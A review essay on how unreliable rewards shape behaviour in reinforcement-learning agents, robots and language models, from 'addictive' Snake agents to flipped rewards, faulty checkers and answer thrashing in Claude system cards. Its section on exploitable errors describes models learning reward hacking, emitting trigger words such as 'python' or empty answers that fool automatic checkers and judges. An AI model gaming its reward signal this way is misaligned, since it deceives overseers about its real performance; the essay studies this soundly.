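Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a "drug" fruit to the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The drug gave a larger immediate reward than an ordinary seed but made the snake grow much faster, making later play harder. Its effects were the same every time, so the conflict was between early and late reward. Agents trained with the drug scored worse than agents for which it had no effect.

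The evidence that these agents were addicted is weak. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition that would guarantee addiction. On their 8 by 8 grid, it requires (k − 1)/γ to exceed 60, where k is the drug's reward divided by the seed's. They state that their strongest setting meets this condition, but with k = 6 and γ = 0.9 the value is only 5.6. The agents may have just learned the game badly.

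A model of obsession and compulsion shows more clearly that a fault inside the learner can be enough to cause disordered behaviour. Sato, Shimomura and Morita (2023), in *Opponent learning with different representations in the cortico-basal ganglia pathways*, simulated an agent that moves between states of relief and obsession. Each stay in the obsession state brings a penalty of 1. The agent can perform a compulsive act, such as checking a lock, which brings a penalty of 0.01 and restores relief half the time, or do something else, which brings no penalty but restores relief only 10% of the time. The best policy is to ignore the intrusive thought and never enter the obsession state.

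Agents that learned equally from good and bad surprises found this policy. Sato and colleagues then combined two learning systems in one agent. The first learned mostly from good surprises and valued an action partly by the actions likely to follow it. The second learned mostly from bad surprises and valued each action separately. The combined agent kept returning to the obsession state because the reward for relief spread back to the action that had led into the obsession, while the penalty for staying there did not spread as far.

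The rules and penalties never changed, and the agent could always observe its current state. In longer simulations the cycle eventually stopped, but it persisted when the researchers made the learned values fade by 0.1% per step. So such an agent can behave compulsively for a long time even when its feedback is entirely consistent.

Some robots behave strangely because of a setting that their builders adjust directly. *Neurorobotic Models of Neurological Disorders* (Pronin, Wellacott and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot built by Krichmar, whose controller simulated the effects of brain chemicals. In an open arena, the robot behaved more anxiously with high simulated serotonin and took more risks with high simulated dopamine. The paper also describes robots by Lewis and Cañamero that had to feed, avoid damage and groom themselves. When the grooming target was set too high, many groomed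 until they ran out of energy, but a slightly raised target improved the robots' average condition.

In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024), a small robot collected cylinders as if they were food. Lowering its simulated dopamine slowed the robot until it could no longer start moving, and raising it could make the robot switch more often between activities. The robot was not learning from reward, so noisy rewards did not cause the switching, though an observer who saw only that behaviour might think they did.

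### The missing experiment

No study in this section varies only the consistency of reward in a navigating robot and then measures switching, turning back, avoidance and haste. Prasad's experiment with shuffled penalties comes closest, but it tests only one behaviour in one task. A study that measured all four would not be hard to run in simulation, and a designer could then repeat it with a physical robot.

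Suppose a trainer gives the robot +1 at the right dock and −1 at the left. One group of robots receives these rewards reliably. For a second group, the link flips the sign of 20% of the rewards, which would shrink the averages to +0.6 and −0.6. The experimenter therefore scales the rewards to +1.67 and −1.67, so the averages stay at +1 and −1 and only the variation differs. A third group receives reliable rewards, but the docks swap values once during training. All the robots have the same map, learning rate, exploration rule and number of trips.

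The experimenter would then switch off random choice and compare counts of the four behaviours with limits set in advance. Next, the experimenter would make the rewards reliable for every group and continue training to see whether any odd behaviour lasted. Clearing the value estimates at the end would confirm that the behaviour came from learning. Another set of robots could learn from recordings of the first group's trips instead of choosing their own. If only the robots that chose their own trips became avoidant, selective sampling would be the likely cause.

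If 10% of the reliably trained robots became avoidant and 40% of those with flipped rewards did, the experiment would need about 32 robots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five robots per group, as in Prasad's recovery experiment, one case out of five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%.

### Is "neurotic" the right word?

Howard's best argument for calling these behaviours "neurotic" is that they are remnants of strategies that once worked, not malfunctions in the ordinary sense. An engineer who treats avoidance as a bug will look for an error in the code and may find none, because the program is responding as it should to its past experience. The word "neurotic" directs attention to that experience.

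The comparison with people has also had some practical use. Therapists who treat phobias encourage patients to face what they fear and give up the habits that help them avoid it. Prasad based the penalty for taking the safe route on this method, and the penalty worked where a reward for courage had failed. But the hot stove effect leads to the same treatment without any psychology, since an agent that never samples a route needs something to make it do so.

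The main objection is anthropomorphism, or crediting machines with human feelings and motives. Howard tries to avoid this by saying that fear in a machine is operational and comes from cost models and risk estimates. But he also likens a robot that keeps making tiny improvements to its plan to a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and he calls his method of breeding difficult test worlds a form of psychoanalysis. Some of the faults come from rounding errors or the order of items in a list, which have no obvious counterpart in a troubled person.

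A psychiatric label can also hide differences in cause. Pronin and colleagues describe experiments by Idei and colleagues on a robot that played a ball game with a person. The researchers varied the robot's estimate of how precise its senses were. Estimates that were too high or too low both led to repetition and freezing, but through different processes in the network. A label based on behaviour would have put both cases in one category, although they needed opposite adjustments.

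"Neurotic" is safest as a description of behaviour, with the cause stated separately. An engineer can work out what to test from "neurotic-like avoidance after a penalty was removed", but not from "the robot is neurotic". Prasad similarly calls the seven disorders computational analogies rather than clinical equivalents, and notes that nobody has checked the labels against data from people or animals.

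### Evidence from people

In personality psychology, neuroticism is a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions. Calling the agents neurotic would be more than a metaphor if anxious or depressed people learned and made choices in the same distinctive way, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

Rupprechter, Stankevicius and colleagues (2018), in *Major Depression Impairs the Use of Reward Values for Decision-Making*, tested 15 people with depression and 17 without. Participants saw each abstract pattern four times, sometimes followed by a reward. They then chose between a pattern and an alternative with a stated chance of reward. The patients' choices followed the odds less closely, with an average slope of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for people without depression. Exploration does not explain the difference, because each pattern came up in only one decision and participants didn't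 learn their results until the end.

The patients also scored much higher on neuroticism (46 against 30), so the result is consistent with a link between neuroticism and variable choice. It cannot establish one, because the groups also differed in depression and the patients remembered the rewards less well. In earlier data from healthy people, Rupprechter and colleagues found that those with higher neuroticism scores expected less reward from the patterns. Such pessimism would lead to avoidance more than to erratic choice.

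A larger analysis, Pike and Robinson's (2022) *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, produced two different results from the same 27 articles, which covered 3,085 people, 1,242 of them with a mood or anxiety disorder. Each article had fitted a learning model to people's choices. A conventional comparison found no clear difference in learning rates, but the patients' choices were more random by about a fifth of a standard deviation, as if they had a higher softmax temperature.

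The articles had used different tasks and models, so Pike and Robinson also simulated how each participant would have behaved on the same five tasks, then fitted the same set of models to all the simulated choices. The difference in randomness almost vanished, but the patients learned slightly faster from punishment, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen patient would therefore have a higher punishment learning rate than a randomly chosen control only 53% of the time.

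The paper gives this estimate a range of 0.107 to 0.108, which is far too narrow for a sample of about 3,000 people. The analysis drew on millions of simulated results, so the range mostly reflects the size of the simulation. A rough calculation from the number of participants gives a range of about 0.03 to 0.18. The simulated tasks were also poor at separating reward learning from punishment learning when the two were linked, though Pike and Robinson report that the result held when they used only tasks without this problem.

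Faster learning from punishment would have a clear effect on a robot, and it gives a precise meaning to Howard's idea of exaggerated experience. Suppose a dock pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the robot has a learning rate of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones. Its estimate V stops drifting when the two pulls balance:

0.1 × (1 − V) = 0.2 × (1 + V)

This gives V = −1/3, although the dock's true average is 0. The robot would then choose a dock that always gave a reward of 0 over this one, and more visits would not correct the error. If this dock also gave a reward of 0 every time, both learning rates would bring the estimate to 0, so this kind of underestimate appears only when the rewards vary.

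## How feedback reliability affects the stability of learned policies

Many researchers have deliberately made an agent's rewards unreliable and measured the effect, though few have done so with navigating robots. Most report an average score, which shows how much reward the agents collected but can hide large differences in what they did.

### What an average score can hide

Suppose ten robots train separately at the fork, where the left dock gives 10 units and the right dock gives 11. Nine learn to go right on every trip, and the tenth learns to always go left. In a second group of ten, every robot goes right on 90% of its trips. Both groups average 10.9 units per trip, but the variation is between training runs in the first group and between trips by the same robot in the second. Instability can also appear only later in training, as when Vivanti and colleagues' agents abandoned the better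 arm.

In 2024 Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return*, proposed ways to measure variation between trips, which they call policy reproducibility. They run a finished policy many times and record its return, the total reward from each run. They then calculate the median absolute deviation, or MAD (the paper also calls it the mean absolute deviation, but the formula uses medians):

MAD = median( |R − median(R)| )

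For returns of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 20, the median is 10 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 10. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 1. The return of 20 has little effect on the MAD, which is useful when a few odd runs would otherwise distort the result.

To compare policies, they subtract a multiple of this spread from the average return. The result is a lower confidence bound:

LCB = average return − α × MAD

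Here α is the weight the user places on consistency, not a learning rate. If one policy averages 10 with a MAD of 3 and another averages 9 with a MAD of 1, the first is better when α is below 0.5 and the second when it is above.

The paper's opening example shows a weakness of the MAD. One robot cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, while a second cooks a slightly less good breakfast every day. If a superb breakfast scores 10, a burnt one 0 and the second robot's 8.5, both robots average 8.5. Both also have a MAD of 0, because more than half of each robot's scores equal its median, so no value of α would separate them. The standard deviation would separate them, since it is about 3.6 for the first robot and 0 for the second. Flageat and colleagues also report results with the standard deviation, which is the safer choice when the rare runs matter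 most.

Researchers tested four learning methods on two simulated walking robots, with ten training runs per method and 256 test runs of each policy. On the four-legged Ant robot, two methods that learn value estimates step by step had MADs of 1.7 and 0.7 without reward noise, and 78 and 80 with it. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly make random changes to a policy and move it towards the variants with the highest total reward, had a MAD of 0.34. A version that also favoured policies with consistent returns had a MAD of 0.10. Noise during testing cannot account for the large values, because all four methods faced the same noise and one had a MAD of only 0.10.

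The steadier methods earned less on average, at least in the Ant task without added noise. Stability is worth having only alongside a reasonable return, since a robot that hardly moved would also be highly reproducible. On the other robot, HalfCheetah, all four methods already varied a lot without reward noise, and adding noise raised their MADs by only 20% to 41%.

### Flipped rewards in games

Wang and colleagues tested their corrected-reward formula on video games and two control tasks. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 for every step, up to 200. The researchers changed some of these rewards to −1. The table gives average scores for ordinary Q-learning and a neural-network version, using either raw rewards or rewards corrected with estimated flip rates.

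| Noise level | Q-learning, raw | Q-learning, corrected | Network, raw | Network, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 170.0 | 181.9 | 187.8 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | 134.9 | 161.1 | 168.6 | 200.0 |
| 0.7 | 56.6 | 172.1 | 11.8 | 191.3 |

If the noise level is the chance that +1 arrives as −1, the average reward per step is 0.8 at the lowest level and 0.4 at the middle one. The best policy is still to keep the pole up, and the agents with raw rewards mostly do so. At a noise level of 0.7, the average is −0.4, so an agent does best to let the pole fall as soon as possible. The network's score of 11.8 therefore probably shows that it successfully learned to drop the pole, which is the wrong task.

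The corrected scores at a noise level of 0.7 are harder to explain. The agents estimated flip rates by majority vote, which should fail when most rewards are false. Perhaps they had extra information about which reading was wrong, or the noise level is not simply a flip rate.

On five Atari games, agents using PPO also did much worse as the noise increased. With uncorrected rewards, the score on Phoenix fell from 4,609 at a noise level of 0.1 to 2,600 at 0.3 and 127 at 0.7. Wang and colleagues report that correcting the rewards with estimated noise rates raised scores by 81% at the middle noise level. But this figure is based on total raw scores across games with very different scales, and Carnival alone accounts for about 70% of the gain. On Seaquest, the correction lowered the score from 409 to 262.

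CartPole agents trained on averaged but uncorrected rewards generally failed to reach the best policy, whereas averaging often helped agents that already used corrected rewards. This is mathematically expected, since averaging reduces variation but leaves any bias in place.

Most of these comparisons used only three training runs, which is too few to estimate how often training would fail. The results are also several years old. Researchers have since applied corrections of this kind to language models, where the gains with real faulty checkers have been smaller.

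### Can unreliable rewards improve learning?

On CartPole, agents with corrected rewards sometimes learned faster than agents with perfect ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining variation made the agents explore more.

Vivanti and colleagues describe a similar finding in people. The psychologists Gureckis and Love added four levels of random noise to the rewards in a task called "Farming on Mars". Some participants had kept choosing an option that gave lower but steadier rewards. A little noise improved performance, and a lot made it worse. The proposed reason is that slightly inconsistent results made people doubt simple explanations they had settled on too early, so they tried the alternatives. With too much noise, they could no longer tell which option was better.

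This result fits the hot stove effect, but added noise would not help a learner that already explores enough. The result also does not show that noise is the best way to encourage exploration, since an experimenter could have told people to try both options more often.

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) claim in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning* that randomly timed penalties can help robots learn. They trained a simulated arm to slide an object to a target. The arm normally received −1 for each step until the object arrived and 0 afterwards, and the researchers added a further reward or penalty at randomly chosen steps. Their best result came from an extra penalty of 5 on half the steps before the object reached the target. Extra rewards of +1 made learning worse, and when they came on more than half the steps, the arm more or less stopped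 learning.

These results are weak evidence about the effects of inconsistency, because the additions also changed the average reward. One of the best settings added −1 at every step, which is perfectly consistent. A more likely explanation is the training method, which relabels failed attempts as if the arm had been aiming for wherever the object ended up. These relabelled steps always received a reward of 0. Extra penalties widened the gap between them and ordinary failures, whereas an extra +1 raised the reward for an ordinary failure to 0, so the reward no longer distinguished the two.

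Vargas and colleagues also claim that the random penalties made results more similar between training runs. Their experiments cannot show this because all training used the same random seed, the number that sets the sequence of chance events. They used several seeds only in the tests.

### Misleading guidance

*Navigating Errors* (Edmondson and Petrick, 2025) studied a fault closer to the mistakes of a careless trainer. Agents had to cross a simple map to a goal in the opposite corner. An extra reward at each step guided them along the edges of the map, while agents without guidance preferred to go diagonally. Edmondson and Petrick reversed the guidance at rates from 0 to 0.5, so that good moves looked bad and bad moves good. They trained each of four algorithms 15 times at each rate.

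Tabular Q-learning took about twice as long to learn at an error rate of 0.1, but still learned fairly reliably until the rate approached 0.4. On the same grid, deep Q-networks (DQN) became unstable above 0.1, although at rates up to 0.3 only one of 60 agents had failed to find a good policy by the end of training. On a second map, where the agent was a rolling ball, PPO was hardly affected at rates up to 0.3 but collapsed at 0.5. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns value estimates and a policy together, was clearly unstable at 0.3 and unreliable at 0.4.

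At error rates below 0.5, the feedback still favours the right action on average, so the failures near 0.4 must come from slow or unstable learning rather than from a change in the best policy. By the formula for flipped rewards, an agent needs about nine times as much experience at 0.3 as at 0.1, and nearly five times as much at 0.4 as at 0.3. With a fixed amount of training, this steep rise would look like a sudden threshold.

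At 0.5, the guidance carries no information and is worse than having none. PPO could learn the task without guidance but collapsed when half the guidance was wrong. The random extra rewards seem to have masked the reward for reaching the goal.

Edmondson and Petrick suggest that DQN and SAC suffered more because they store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly, so each false signal harms learning many times. Q-learning and PPO discard past experiences. This explanation is plausible, but DQN also differs from tabular Q-learning in using a neural network. The researchers propose recalculating the guidance each time the agent reuses an experience, which would test the explanation directly.

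Random changes in the size of the guidance did much less harm than reversals. Agents first switched from following the edges to taking the diagonal, and learning failed only when the noise could exceed the largest guidance signal.

The researchers also mapped the agents' routes. SAC agents tried many routes while training but ended up following the edges. PPO agents often took the diagonal in tests, although they had not used it in training, and Edmondson and Petrick do not explain why. Both routes reached the goal, so a count of successes would not have shown the difference.

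### A teacher who stops helping

A human teacher may be generous at first and then lose interest. In *Coping with the variability in humans reward during simulated human-robot interactions*, Dromnelle, Girard and colleagues (2020) simulated this with a robot arm that had to put three coloured cubes into matching boxes. One learner used Q-learning, a second built a model of the task and used it to plan ahead, and a third switched between these two methods. The researchers ran each learner 50 times.

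The Q-learner needed about 300 congratulations from the simulated teacher to reach its best success rate, the planner needed 50 and the switching robot 30. The switching robot therefore depended much less than the Q-learner on a teacher who might lose interest. It matched the Q-learner's final performance and used little more computing time.

Dromnelle and colleagues conclude too broadly that their robot performs well however variable the human feedback is. The simulated teacher did not respond about 10% of the time, but it never praised a wrong action. Praise made the robot more likely to repeat the action the next time it was in the same situation, but it was not a reward, and the actual reward for finishing the task was always correct.

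The planner might do badly if its rewards were unreliable. It stores only the most recent reward for each move, which amounts to a learning rate of 1, so one false reward would replace everything it had learned about that move's payoff.

### Language models and faulty checkers

Since 2025, much of the research on unreliable rewards has concerned language models trained with automatic checkers, which usually mark a group of answers to each question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the checker is wrong.

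Such errors are common. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as checkers tend to accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one such model accepted a third of the wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none.

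Random errors in the rewards do little harm to some models. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When 50% were reversed, it learned nothing, which suggests that the gain at 40% came from the remaining signal. But Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The theory by Rad and colleagues predicts that learning would only slow at that rate, so one model's tolerance for errors is a poor guide to another's.

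The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are grouped. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered the best score by less than 2 points, while reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered it by between 3.0 and 4.7 points. Reversing whole groups leaves the comparisons within most groups correct, whereas scattered errors slightly distort the comparisons in many groups.

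Studies of less random errors have found worse results. Training a model with judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If an 81% accurate judge erred at random and equally often on right and wrong answers, the model should still have improved, because the average reward gap between right and wrong answers would be 62% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.19). The judges' mistakes were therefore probably not random.

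### When random rewards seem to work

Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

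Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a choice. Suppose the limit is 20%. A choice with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before the limit stops it, but its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random updates therefore don't quite cancel out, and on balance they favour what the model already does most. Qwen often reasons about mathematics in a style that resembles computer code, which works well for it, so strengthening the habit could raise its score.

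*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are, rather than teaching it anything about the task. But Gupta and Joshi describe work arguing that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, which it attributes to the strength of the original model.

Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on meaningless rewards makes the model more likely to retrieve memorised answers. This would explain why the gain mostly disappeared on newer problems, but it doesn't easily explain the reported gains in other model families.

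The stage of training may matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied correct and random rewards to versions of a model saved at different points in its initial training. The earliest versions barely improved with either. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and some runs that started from versions saved midway through initial training also reached high accuracy with random rewards. Because others did not, a single run could be misleading.

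These results affect how to interpret claims that a model tolerates faulty rewards. If a model improves almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones, its score is little evidence of what it learned from the feedback. Gupta and Joshi recommend including a random-reward comparison and using more than one model family. The second recommendation matters because 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

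### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A low rate of error can ruin a policy if the policy can learn to cause the errors. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the trigger word "python". True accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it gave the model too little advantage.

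The damage depends on whether the model produces the trigger often enough to learn that it is rewarded. Similarly, the corrupt tile in Everitt and colleagues' grid harmed only agents that found it. Occasional access to a perfect checker helped, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger.

Real checkers have similar weaknesses. When Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted. At that rate, someone who trained only three models would have a one in eight chance of seeing no collapse. Retraining the judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search found other inputs that still fooled it up to 31% of the time.

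Wrongly rejected answers can also change behaviour. Models trained with a checker that rejected answers in English learned to answer in Chinese. Switching to Chinese was the best response to the rewards they received, though an observer might call it avoidance, since nothing was wrong with the English answers.

Some models are trained without an outside checker, and their own most common answer counts as correct. This feedback can become less accurate as the model learns from it. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward the model received kept rising. Across three other models trained this way, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable for the model and only 0.7% became newly solvable. Average accuracy still stayed level or improved, presumably because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve some of the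 time.

### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes behaviour that looks much more like dithering. During training, the model sometimes alternated between two answers to the same problem, which the card calls "answer thrashing". In the card's example, the model calculates a triangle's area as 24 square centimetres but keeps writing 48. It notices the error, complains about it repeatedly, calculates 24 again, and gives 48 as its final answer.

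Anthropic reports that it often saw this wavering on problems where the label used to assign rewards was wrong. A natural explanation is that training had rewarded the wrong answer to this problem, while rewards on thousands of other problems had strengthened correct calculation. The model then had two learned tendencies that led to different answers. If the label here was 48, the model settled on the answer that training had rewarded.

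The evidence for this cause is an association, and "often" allows for other causes. A direct test would be to train copies of a model on the same problems, giving some copies correct labels and others wrong ones, and count how often each copy changed its answer.

The wrong label would also have given the same false reward every time, like the faulty contact at the left dock. An ordinary Q-learning robot would settle on the wrong dock without wavering, because the reward is its only evidence. The model wavers because it can also work out the answer. In this respect it resembles Maier's fixated rats, which hesitated at the locked card and then jumped at it anyway.

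Whether thrashing is neurotic-like again depends on which reward counts. An answer of 48 may earn full marks under the faulty label, but it loses the true reward for solving the problem. Anthropic also found that internal features linked to panic and frustration were active during these episodes. It says it is uncertain whether welfare applies to the model at all, but the reversals can be counted either way.

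*Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of a later Anthropic system card, reports the behaviour in about 0.01% of transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, roughly 70% less than for Opus 4.6. That implies about one transcript in 3,000 for the older model. In most cases the newer model recovers and completes its task. One case involved a variable name in a program rather than the answer to a calculation, so a wrong answer label may not be the only cause.

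### Tolerance of errors, and what the scores leave out

The direction of the errors mattered more than their rate. Agents often coped with random errors in 10% to 30% of their feedback, and some coped with 40%, though they usually learned more slowly. They did badly when the errors changed which behaviour earned the most reward, either because most rewards were reversed or because the agent had found a way to trigger false ones. These percentages are not general safety limits because the experiments differed in their algorithms, tasks and amount of training.

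There is much less evidence about behaviour. Vivanti and colleagues counted how many agents had settled on the poorer arm, which measures avoidance. Edmondson and Petrick mapped routes, and several language-model studies counted how often a model used a trigger. Answer thrashing is the only clear case of dithering, and it was observed during training rather than in an experiment that varied the rewards. None of these studies measured haste.

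Dithering is unlikely to be obvious from the score alone. If the robot at the fork turned back once on a fifth of its trips and then went on to the better dock, it would lose about 0.38 of a possible 9.9, or less than 4%. An experimenter who looked only at average reward could easily attribute that loss to chance, though anyone watching the robot would notice it turning back.
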